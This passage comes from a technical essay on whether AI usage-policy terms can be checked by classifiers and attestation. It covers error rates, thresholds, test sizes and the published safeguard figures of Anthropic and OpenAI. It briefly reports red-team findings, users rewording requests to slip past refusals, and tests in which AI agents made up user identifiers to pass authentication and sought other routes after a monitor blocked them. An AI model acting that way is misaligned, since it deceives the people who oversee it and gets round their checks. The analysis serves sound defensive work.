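The remaining terms concern *later conduct and intent*. When the model answers, the act that would break the term hasn't happened yet, or the only evidence of a breach is someone's unstated intent. These terms therefore depend on an enforceable contract. Chae and colleagues note that courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to if the user had no notice of them.

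Outside facts and later conduct can seem hard to tell apart. To place a term, a developer can ask whether anyone could have produced the deciding evidence before the model answered. For example, a system owner can sign an authorisation in advance, but nobody can prove in advance that a customer won't misuse a report next month.

### The same words in two settings

The clearest sign that a classifier lacks the deciding fact is a request that the policy permits from one person and prohibits from another. Anthropic's exceptions and exclusions make such pairs easy to construct:

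| Request | Setting where it complies | Setting where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Find exploitable flaws in the server at this address." | The user owns the server or has the owner's authorisation | The user has no connection with the owner |
| "Map everywhere this phone went last week." | The phone's owner opted in to the tracking | A former partner is following the owner |
| "Rank these applicants for the flat." | A qualified person reviews the ranking, and the applicants know about the AI | The ranking settles the matter and nobody tells them |
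| "Write 5,000 maths problems with worked solutions." | A school prints them as homework | A company uses them to train its own model without permission |

In all four cases, the classifier gets the same input in both settings, so it will give the same score. In the server and phone cases, the settings already differ when the user presses Enter, and a document could prove that difference. In the cases of the applicants and the maths problems, the difference comes later.

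Anthropic tells users that being blocked by its filters "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. Getting an answer doesn't show that the user complied, either.

### Twelve terms from Anthropic's policy

The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The table sorts twelve of the policy's terms as they would apply in the licensing example, where the operator runs the model and the developer can't see the conversations.

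| Term | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| No sexually explicit content | Visible content | The text itself, whoever asks for it |
| No designing or producing chemical or biological weapons | Mostly visible content | The technical detail in the exchange and, for research with peaceful uses too, who is asking |
| No phishing or other fraud | Visible content and outside facts | The wording gives some scams away; for others, whether the sender is who the message claims |
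| No finding vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner" | Outside fact | An agreement between the user and the owner |
| No tracking a person without consent | Outside fact | Whether that person agreed |
| No access that breaks the rules on supported regions | Outside fact | Where the user is, and who the user is |
| No coordinating malicious activity across accounts | Outside fact | Who controls the accounts, and what happened in the other conversations |
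| No making or suggesting decisions to arrest | Visible content and outside facts | The output shows the recommendation, but not whether the case is real |
| No training an AI model on outputs without Anthropic's authorisation | Later conduct | What the user does with saved outputs |
| Tell people when AI helped produce advice to them or a decision about them | Later conduct | What the operator or its customer tells them |
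| Meaningful review by a qualified person | System fact, outside fact and later conduct | The approval step, the reviewer's qualifications and the care taken |
| Limits on machinery that do not depend on the model | System fact about another machine | The design and settings of the equipment's controller |

Only the ban on sexually explicit content falls wholly within what a classifier can check. None of the twelve terms is purely a fact about the machine that runs the model, which is what attestation is best at proving. Anthropic explains that the policy concerns how people use its products, while system facts such as the approved image or the agreed threshold belong in a licence. A developer who wants terms that attestation can check will therefore have to write them rather than copy a usage policy into the licence.

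Some of the rows are debatable. Biological weapons could go under outside facts, since a vaccine laboratory may ask some of the same questions as someone who intends harm. Anthropic runs a life sciences verification programme that can adjust the safeguards for approved users, which suggests that the text alone doesn't always show whether a use is acceptable. Still, detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, unlike a server scan, are dangerous in nearly anyone's hands, so a classifier can identify many violations from the text.

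The content of an output doesn't always show whether it violates the term on arrests. A crime novelist may want a fictional detective to recommend an arrest, and the policy allows legal research and analysis by police forces and courts. A classifier that flagged every output recommending an arrest would catch most of the clear violations, along with a good deal of fiction and coursework.

Whether a fact can help check compliance depends on who can observe it. A developer running its own service can compare accounts and see that forty of them sent nearly identical requests within an hour. A classifier that scores each exchange separately inside the operator's trusted execution environment can't detect this pattern. Measured software could keep a running count of similar requests, but the count wouldn't show whether the forty accounts belonged to one person or to a class of students doing the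 same assignment.

The operator's own compliance with the ban on training can be partly checked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes "compute accounting", in which chips issue receipts for each job. If the receipts add up to the full capacity of a company's data centres and none is for training, the company has shown that it trained nothing there. The receipts don't cover chips that belong to somebody else, so a customer who has saved the outputs could still train on them elsewhere.

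Design can move a disclosure term to a different class. Anthropic also requires consumer chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. If the measured software inserts that notice itself, the disclosure becomes a system fact. A notice about a decision is harder, because it usually reaches the person later and by another route. *What Can Be Enforced?* includes a similar problem, a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A program that checks each action beforehand can't enforce this rule, because it can't take the payment back if no confirmation comes. Reversing the order solves the problem. The software can withhold a decision until it has a letter containing the notice, although it can't ensure that somebody then posts the letter.

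### How OpenAI's wording changes the class

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover many of the same topics. Some seemingly small differences in wording change what a check would need.

Anthropic prohibits all sexually explicit content. OpenAI's list has no such general ban for adults, but it prohibits "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". The system cannot observe whether the person in a picture consented, so part of OpenAI's narrower term is harder to check than Anthropic's blanket ban. The blanket ban is an example of Schneider's stricter rule. It is easier to enforce because it also prohibits content that most people would consider harmless.

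Anthropic prohibits using outputs to train any AI model without its authorisation. To establish a breach, it would have to show that the training took place and that it never gave permission, and it can show the second from its own records. OpenAI prohibits supplying training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. Establishing a breach of that term depends on what the other company intends to do with its model, and people can honestly disagree about that. OpenAI also applies the term to outputs that a company generated for another purpose, such as an evaluation, and later used for training. A check made before the training began could not detect that breach.

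OpenAI's term on high-stakes decisions is easier to enforce with software than Anthropic's. OpenAI prohibits automating these decisions "without human review", and software that holds each decision until a person approves it comes close to meeting that requirement. Anthropic requires meaningful review by a qualified person who has the authority to change the result, so the same software would meet only part of its requirement.

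A single bullet in OpenAI's list can also span several classes. One bars tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". A public register can confirm the licence, but someone has to judge whether the involvement was appropriate. The same bullet forbids stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials, which a classifier can look for in the output.

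### Terms with parts in different classes

Since so many terms are mixtures, it makes sense to split them before deciding how to check them. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) offers a precedent from American medical privacy law. It works with the 84 clauses of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on transmitting health information, which earlier research had expressed as logical formulas. Each element of a formula is either objective, meaning that a program can decide it, for instance from logs, or subjective, meaning that a person must decide it. The paper's algorithm settles whatever the log allows and outputs a "residual policy" containing only what still needs an answer.

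They estimated that a program could settle every element in 17 of the 84 clauses, and at least 80% of the elements in another 24. People would have to settle more than 20% of the elements in each of the remaining 43. A usage policy would probably do worse, because these figures are for a law with fairly precise definitions and depend on senders labelling messages truthfully. But the method transfers well. From a list of the elements a program can't settle, the developer can see exactly which questions to put to a person or write into the contract.

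Breaking a prohibition usually requires several conditions to hold at once, so a safeguard that reliably prevents one of them can be enough to ensure compliance. For example, the term on vulnerabilities prohibits only searching for flaws without authorisation. If the safeguard reliably blocks every search for flaws, nobody can break the term with this model, and the system doesn't need to check authorisation. Such a block also stops legitimate security testers from using the model. An operator whose users are all schoolchildren may accept that, but one that serves security firms would have no useful product to offer them.

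A requirement works the opposite way, because every part has to be met and checking one part doesn't show that the others are met. Anthropic's term on review is an example. Suppose a landlord's software uses the model to recommend refusing a tenant.

Measured software can hold the refusal until somebody with a reviewer's account approves it. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, treats rules that allow an action only after a particular check as enforceable by a monitor. Attestation can then show that the approval step exists, but the log records only that "approve" was clicked from a reviewer's account.

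Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. A register can confirm the licence, and an employer can vouch for the training. These are facts from outside the system, so the approval step can use them only if someone links the evidence to the account.

The hardest part to check is whether the review was meaningful. The developer can weaken the term in the way Pretschner and colleagues suggest, by testing how long the reviewer had the file open before approving it. The software can record this time, and a reviewer who approves a ten-page file after two seconds hasn't reviewed it meaningfully. The test meets their condition because anyone who fails it has also broken the original term. Passing it proves very little, since a reviewer who knows about the timer can open the file and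 wait before approving it, without reading it.

The policy's exceptions can reduce the number of cases that need approval. In a few areas, and where the law permits, Anthropic doesn't require review before acting on a recommendation that is wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full. Software can compare the amount claimed with the amount recommended and send the case to a reviewer only if the recommendation is lower. This check compares two numbers, so it belongs with the system facts, provided that the amount claimed is recorded correctly.

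### Could a better model work out the context?

This sorting might seem to underestimate language models. A good model can assess a request in the context of the whole conversation. It can detect that a self-described security tester doesn't know what a penetration test is, or that a "bank employee" is writing from a free email account. Earlier classifiers couldn't do this. On this view, outside facts are content that today's classifiers are too weak to interpret, and the class will shrink as models improve.

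There is something in this. People do give themselves away, and a model that picks up more clues will make fewer mistakes. The limit is how much information the conversation contains, and *What Can Be Enforced?* makes that limit exact. Let $I$ be everything the safeguard knows before it decides, and let $\beta$ be the highest miss rate that the developer will accept. The best that any rule can do is

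$$\text{roc}_I(\beta) = \min\{\text{false-block rate} : \text{miss rate} \leq \beta\},$$

where the minimum is over all rules that use only $I$. The theorem states that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better than this. A more capable model can get closer to the limit but can't pass it.

In the extreme case, authorised and unauthorised users send exactly the same texts in the same proportions. A rule that blocks a share $b$ of one group's requests must then block the same share of the other's. Its false-block rate is $b$ and its miss rate is $1-b$, so they always add up to 1, just as they would if the rule blocked requests at random.

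Real conversations are usually somewhere in between. For example, a model might receive 1,000 requests to find flaws in a server, 900 from people with authorisation and 100 from people without it. Suppose 30 of the unauthorised users write something that reveals they lack authorisation, and the other 70 write what a professional would. The best possible classifier can block the 30 without blocking anyone else, which leaves a miss rate of 70%. To catch half of the remaining 70, it would have to block about half of the 900 legitimate requests. A more intelligent model wouldn't improve these numbers, because nothing in the 70 requests distinguishes them from legitimate ones.

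Even the 30 may not last, because the theorem assumes that blocking doesn't change what people send. The paper separately treats the case where it does. A person whose request to get into "my ex-wife's laptop" fails can try again with "my laptop". As users learn which details lead to a refusal, the dishonest ones leave them out, which removes the evidence the better model used.

False information can come from an AI agent as well as from the user. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* discusses tests in which models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and looked for other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. A safeguard that accepts an identity just because it appears in the agent's request may be accepting one the agent invented.

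Extra information changes the limit. If every authorised user could present a statement signed by the server's owner, and the safeguard could verify the signature, even a simple program could separate authorised from unauthorised users almost perfectly. It also helps if a model can look up whether a company's public bug-bounty programme covers a particular server, although the model can't learn from the listing whether the user intends to follow the programme's rules.

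## Setting a threshold and measuring what gets through

When a request or an output shows by itself whether it breaks a term, the developer needs a classifier whose error rates it has measured, not a signed document. To build one, the developer turns the term into policy rules, writes labelled examples, has the classifier score them, chooses a threshold, and tests the result on fresh examples. Each step replaces the term with something easier to measure and loses some of its meaning.

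### From a term to a rule

The licence in the running example forbids fraudulent messages. "Fraudulent" is too vague for sorting examples, so the developer might write a narrower rule: block any request for a message that poses as a bank, a public authority or an employer and asks the reader for a password or a payment. Two people applying this rule to the same text could usually agree. But it misses investment scams and fake romances, where nobody poses as anything official, and it also catches genuine letters from banks.

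Anthropic made a similar trade with its term on finding vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation, since the text of a request seldom shows whether the owner has authorised the work. According to IT Brief, a technology news site, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign uses. In the dual-use groups, the same skill serves attackers and defenders. The classifier has to sort requests by features it can detect, and one of these is the form of the code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same work on compiled binaries, the form in which software runs, because attackers use that technique more often.

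This rule does not depend on authorisation at all. It blocks a security tester who has a signed contract but only a binary, and it allows someone with bad intentions to go through a stranger's open-source project. Anthropic acknowledges the innocent uses and blocks them anyway. The rule is reasonable, but an operator can enforce it perfectly without enforcing the acceptable-use term.

Anthropic's support pages also list "any request with stated malicious intent" as prohibited at every level of access. A classifier can check for this easily because the intent is written in the request, but the check misses malicious users who don't state their intent.

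Rules can also start out too broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed the rules. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and spelled out the benign uses in detail. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the new rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks, where the system hands a flagged request to a less capable model, fell by about 85%. On harmful requests that the classifier misses, Anthropic says only that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, so readers cannot tell whether the change let more harmful requests through.

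### Examples, labels and scores

Next, people label examples according to the rule. For the fraud rule, the developer needs obvious scams, ordinary business letters and many borderline cases, such as a fake phishing email for staff training, a scam letter in a crime novel, or a debt collector's blunt but lawful demand. Labellers will disagree about some of these, and the majority's decisions define fraud for the classifier.

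Wrong labels also limit how precise a measurement can be. Suppose the developer wants to show that the classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of prohibited requests, but three of the 3,000 test examples labeled prohibited are actually harmless. If the classifier correctly lets those three through, they will count as misses, and its measured miss rate will be at least 0.1% even if it catches every request that is really prohibited.

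The choice of examples matters as much as the labels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tests its misuse monitor on a mix of borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hasn't appeared in real traffic. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. A set like this helps expose weaknesses, but the monitor's error rates on it won't match those on ordinary traffic, as OpenAI points out about another of its deliberately difficult test sets. In the licensing example, the developer can't collect real cases from the operator because the conversations stay inside the TEE, so it has to write its examples or take them from its own service.

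The developer must also decide what counts as caught before measuring the catch rate. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which three Claude models screened 844 records of biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 7% of the benign sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 with 83% and 38%. The measured catch rate changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether refusals were left out or counted as correct alarms. Someone who wants to know whether the user got help should count refusals, but they are poor evidence that the model recognised the toxin, since Sonnet 5 also refused more than a third of the benign sequences.

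The amount of text that the classifier scores at once also matters. Cunningham and colleagues, who built Anthropic's safeguard against weapons questions, replaced two classifiers that judged prompts and answers separately with one that judges each answer alongside its prompt. An answer can look harmless when read without the question. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older arrangement over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000.

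### Choosing between two settings

The classifier gives every example a score, and the developer picks the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold catches more prohibited requests but also blocks more permitted ones. This tradeoff gets much worse as prohibited requests become rarer.

Suppose the operator's users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Setting A puts the threshold at 0.6, and setting B puts it at the 0.8 in the licence. These error rates are invented, but they are plausible ones:

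| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests caught | 950 (95%) | 700 (70%) |
| Prohibited requests missed | 50 | 300 |
| Permitted requests blocked | 4,995 (0.5%) | about 500 (0.05%) |
| Total blocks | 5,945 | about 1,200 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 58% |

Setting A wrongly blocks only one permitted request in 200, yet more than four in five of its blocks fall on people who did nothing wrong. There are 999 permitted requests for every prohibited one, so even a tiny error rate on the permitted side produces more blocks than all the real fraud. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are prohibited, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-block rate, then

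$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

With the same classifier and threshold, the share of blocked requests that are actually prohibited would rise from setting A's 16% to 66% if one request in 100 were prohibited, and fall to about 2% if only one in 10,000 were. An operator who complains that nearly all the blocks are mistakes may therefore have a good classifier and users who rarely send prohibited requests.

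Moving from B to A stops 250 more prohibited requests and blocks about 4,500 more permitted ones, or about 18 for each extra prohibited request stopped. The developer should prefer A if it thinks that one missed request does more than 18 times the harm of one false block. That seems easy to accept for a message that could empty somebody's savings account, but less so for a scam that the sender could have typed in five minutes without a model. A statistical test can't settle how the harms compare, and if the licence requires only that "the safeguard must be effective", the two companies are left to argue about it later.

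Both settings can be attested equally well, and an outsider with two valid hashes can't tell which belongs to A and which to B, or whether either setting is good enough.

Companies often start from one side of the trade-off between blocking benign requests and missing harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues held their classifiers to the same flag rate on WildChat, the public chat collection, and then compared how well they resisted attack. This makes the comparison fair, because any classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means setting classifiers to trigger on requests the company knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that it would annoy people.

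A safeguard can also have more than one cutoff. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-moderation system in production use that has one cutoff for escalating cases that are almost certainly bad and another for releasing those that are almost certainly fine. Cases in between stay under the existing controls. The paper withholds the exact thresholds, so outsiders cannot check them. Inside the operator's TEE, no human reviewer is available for the cases in between, but a slower classifier could handle them.

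Anthropic's final system for weapons questions works that way. A probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's own internal activations, watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, the system computes

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and blocks if $z$ is high enough. The decision then depends on two weights and two thresholds, and changing any of the four changes what gets through. All of them need to be in the attested configuration.

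### How many test examples are enough

The last step is to test the chosen setting on examples that weren't used to build it. Even if the classifier catches all $n$ prohibited examples, its miss rate may still be above zero, because the test may not have included any examples it would miss.

Let the true miss rate be $p$. The classifier catches any one example with probability $1-p$, so it catches all $n$ independent examples with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs a test so long that a classifier missing 1% would pass it cleanly less than 5% of the time:

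$$0.99^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07$$

That makes 299 examples. For a miss rate below 0.1%, the same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,995. Since $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, there is an easy shortcut: after $n$ clean results, the upper bound is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which explains this "rule of three" to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley with the excellent title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

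A test with a few misses is still useful, but each miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate. With two misses in 1,000, the observed miss rate is 0.2%. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which two or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time, about 0.63%. A developer that promised to stay below 0.5% hasn't yet shown that it does, even though the observed rate is below that limit.

Statistical software can report a different upper bound than people expect. GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, explains that when there are no failures, the program's "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence, because it reserves half of the allowed error for a lower limit that can't go below zero. After 299 clean results, that convention gives an upper bound of 1.2% instead of 1%. A licence that sets a numerical threshold should state which convention it uses.

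The 1% bound is also a poor forecast of the miss rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. If the developer treats 1% as its estimate, it will expect 10 misses in 1,000 prohibited requests. If it instead assumes before testing that every miss rate is equally likely, 299 clean results give an expected miss rate of about 0.33%, or about three misses. A developer relying on the inflated figure might choose a stricter setting that blocks thousands of honest users for little benefit.

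Winkler and colleagues would rather people used everything they know, including what they knew before the test. For classifiers, that prior knowledge is often a reason to trust a good score less. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items in one benchmark, so a perfect score is partly a sign that the test was too easy.

All these figures assume independent examples. If someone writes ten scam requests and has a model paraphrase each one thirty times, the 300 paraphrases give the developer little more information than the original ten. Cunningham and colleagues avoided a related problem by testing on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were never in the training data. About 1.4% of these succeeded against their best probe. But when they combined classifiers, they chose the weights that performed best on the test set itself. That makes the combined result look better than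 it should, though probably not by much, since equal weights did nearly as well for the pairing they ended up using.

Measuring misses on live traffic would be better still, but they are very hard to find there. Reviewing the blocked requests reveals only false blocks. Under setting A, 50 prohibited requests are hidden among the 994,055 that the safeguard let through, so a reviewer would have to read almost 20,000 of them on average to find one, and in the licensing example nobody is allowed to read any. False blocks are easier to measure because permitted requests are plentiful. If the classifier wrongly blocks none of 5,990 permitted examples, that supports a false-block rate below 0.05%.

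### What a pooled score can hide

A single score for the whole test set can be excellent even if the classifier misses every prohibited request from some users. For example, if a test has 970 prohibited requests in English and 30 in Swahili, a classifier that catches 965 of the English ones and none of the Swahili ones scores 96.5%. If the operator then opens an office in Nairobi and half of the prohibited requests arrive in Swahili, the miss rate rises from 3.5% to about 50%, even though the classifier's files and their hash haven't changed.

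The same thing can happen with a category of misuse, a type of file or a way of sending requests. A classifier that reads only text can't check a scanned letter, however well it scores on typed ones. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that looks for GPT-6 Astra acting outside its user's instructions, but doesn't apply it to the model in one of its programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

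Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives one combined catch rate for all categories of harmful cybersecurity requests, and reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they have no room left to improve on it. A separate chart on finding vulnerabilities in binaries is more informative. It shows that the safeguards on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, missed some prohibited requests, which a combined score could easily have hidden.

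Anthropic tests how its models respond to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take 112 × 299 = 33,488 prohibited examples, without a single miss. Looking for complete gaps takes far fewer. If a classifier catches at least half of the prohibited requests in a given combination, the chance that it misses ten out of ten is at most about one in a thousand. Ten examples per combination, 1,120 in all, would expose nearly every combination where the classifier isn't working. A developer with a small budget should do this first, then spend what is left on measuring the combinations that its operator's users are most likely to use.

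False blocks can also be concentrated in particular topics or among particular users. Cunningham and colleagues set all their classifiers to flag the same share of ordinary chats, but the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows AI releases, quotes Anthropic's estimate that some planned restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent a proportionate share of the traffic, the restrictions would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected.

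### When the bound stops holding

The sample-size calculation is about requests drawn from the same source as the test examples. Write $w_k$ for the share of prohibited requests that are of kind $k$, and $m_k$ for the miss rate on that kind. The overall miss rate is

$$m = \sum_k w_k m_k,$$

and the test measured it for one set of shares. The shares can change without anyone touching the software, as they did in Nairobi.

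Refusal rates most often differ from their target because the users are different. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates are small, but neither matched the target, and one was almost twice the other. An operator serving pharmacists or fraud investigators should expect a much bigger shift.

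New kinds of misuse can get through in ways the test never measured. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more benign requests during everyday coding. The 99% figure applies to one technique that was already known, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would catch techniques reported later.

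Replacing the base model can invalidate earlier test results. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns they detect differ between models. Anthropic's probe likewise reads the activations of the model it protects. If the developer ships new weights to the operator and keeps the old probe, both files may have approved hashes even though no one has tested them together. A classifier that reads only text is more likely to keep working, but it also needs retesting because the new model may phrase its answers differently or do things the old one couldn't.

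The hardest change to allow for is people adapting to the safeguard. A random sample of last month's requests reveals little about someone who watches what the safeguard blocks and tries something else. Companies test for this by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the system. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' final system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as a technique that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. They found no technique that worked on all eight.

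That is good evidence of a strong defence, though the comparison with older systems is less conclusive than it looks. The last-generation system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 on average, and would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries also isn't a miss rate, because a person who finds a working technique can use it repeatedly.

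Outside testers provide a check on the company's own results. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information for none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. By the rule of three, zero out of 100 is compatible with a success rate of up to 3% on similar questions from a similar attacker. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the same model and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. It reported 11 candidate breaks, but by Anthropic's account each consisted of requests that the policy allows individually, so a test that scores single requests would have recorded no misses.

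### Published error rates

Companies publish many numbers about their safeguards, but few are error rates in the sense used here. The best-known recent figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, whose final system would have refused 0.05% of queries in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records a safeguard's decisions without acting on them.

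This is the share of all traffic refused, including both correct and incorrect blocks, so the false-block rate can't be much above 0.05%. But it doesn't show that few prohibited requests get through. On a million requests, 0.05% is 500 blocks, so if the traffic contained 1,000 prohibited requests, at least half of them got through. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer than that, but the refusal rate doesn't show this. A safeguard that has stopped working altogether has a refusal rate of zero, which is relevant to the dispute over "minimal refusal rates" around OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War.

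The size of the improvement is also open to argument. The researchers compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025, a reduction of almost 90%. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, which makes the reduction less than a third. Two of their intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The final system's clear advantage over those two is that it uses about an eighth of the computation of the more efficient one.

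Other published figures use different units. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If a classifier flags 0.1% of requests at random, it will interrupt about 4.9% of sessions that are 50 requests long. Fable 5's safeguards also covered more subjects, with a wider margin.

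SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, came closer to measuring both kinds of error when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, refused harmful biology requests and allowed benign ones. By OpenAI's figures, Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, down from 33.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It blocked 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. The miss rate of 17.1% may overstate the danger, because SecureBio has noted that answers that don't count as refusals can differ a lot in risk.

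Anthropic's system card reports both kinds of error for the Fable 5.1 model with its production classifiers switched off, across all 16 policy areas and seven languages:

| What was tested | Published figure | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons safeguard (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% of queries refused | Unknown | At most about 0.05% |
| Fable 5 safeguards at launch (Anthropic) | Triggered in under 5% of sessions | Unknown | Unknown |
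| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's biology test (OpenAI) | 82.9% of harmful requests refused, 95.3% of benign ones allowed | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (Anthropic) | 94.67% harmless responses, no benign requests refused | 5.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 with the claude.ai system prompt (Anthropic) | 99.53% harmless responses, 0.34% of benign requests refused | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because each test used different requests and defined failure differently. Anthropic's graders, for example, were deliberately strict, and counted as harmful some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

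The last two rows can be compared because Anthropic ran the same tests on the same model. The only difference is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its own website, which reduces the miss rate by a factor of eleven. An operator that receives the weights without those instructions gets the 5.3% miss rate, even if the developer advertises 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found, while building their classifiers, that configuration mistakes could make even a perfect classifier ineffective. A test result applies only to the complete setup that was tested, so whoever runs the test has to record every part of that setup, including the prompt.

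## Certificates that tie test results to the running safeguard

A test report gives a safeguard's miss rate and an attestation gives the hash of the running safeguard, but neither alone shows that the two safeguards are the same. In the licensing example, the developer can check this because it built and tested the classifier and recorded its hash. A regulator or one of the operator's customers has to take the developer's word that it ran the test, and ran it on the same file. The developer has the same problem if the operator supplies its own safeguard and won't reveal how it works. These parties need a signed certificate that binds a test result to the exact software tested.

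### Two proposals from 2004

Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that a hash identifies a program without showing how it behaves, so a party who checks the hash still relies on the vendor's word about what the program does. They also expected lists of approved hashes to become unmanageable. A program with ten optional patches, for example, has 1,024 possible combinations, each with its own hash.

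They proposed running the program on a trusted virtual machine of the kind that runs Java, which controls every step of a program and can analyse its code. A remote party could have the virtual machine check a property, for example that the program uses only a restricted interface with no arbitrary network connections, or could send its own analysis code. The virtual machine would attest to the result, so the remote party would not have to trust the program's vendor. It would still have to trust the virtual machine and every layer beneath it, and would still identify those layers by their hashes.

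In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, worried that powerful companies would use attestation to shut out competitors, for instance by refusing to deal with machines running Linux. They wanted a machine to prove that it had a required property, such as built-in measures that comply with privacy law, without revealing its software. A trusted third party would evaluate each configuration and certify its properties. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) describes this as translating properties into configurations and back, which distinguishes it from the virtual-machine approach. Everyone has to trust the evaluator, so Sadeghi and Stüble wanted a way to detect its misbehaviour. They left open how it would evaluate configurations.

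Nobody can determine a classifier's miss rate by inspecting its weights, so a certificate for a safeguard has to come from running tests. Haldar and colleagues give a similar example. Before a server hands out work in a distributed computation, it has the virtual machine on the receiving computer run a set of arithmetic tests and attest to the results.

### An attested build and an attested audit

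An evaluator's signature on a certificate doesn't prove that the evaluator inspected anything. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) replaces the evaluator with a program that anyone can inspect, running in a TEE. The design is for proprietary software. Because the vendor won't publish the source code, outsiders can't rebuild the software and compute the reference value themselves.

It uses two such programs. The builder, an idea from a 2025 paper by Hugenroth and colleagues, compiles the vendor's private source code $S$ inside a TEE and attests to

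$$d_{\text{build}} = (h_S,\ h_C,\ m_B),$$

where $h_S$ is the hash of the source code, $h_C$ is the hash of the build settings, and $m_B$ is the measurement that the finished program will produce when it runs. The auditor tests the same source code inside a TEE and attests to

$$d_{\text{audit}} = (h_S,\ h_C,\ h_X,\ \text{audit settings},\ \text{verdict}).$$

Here $h_X$ is the hash of any private material that the audit needs, such as a mathematical proof about the code. The verifier sees the audit settings and the verdict in full, but only hashes of everything else. Both certificates contain $h_S$, so the verifier can connect a verdict about source code to a program it can't read.

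The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The vendor puts its source code through the builder and the auditor, and receives the two certificates.
2. The vendor deploys the finished program.
3. The vendor sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The running machine attests in the ordinary way, which gives the verifier its measurement $m$.
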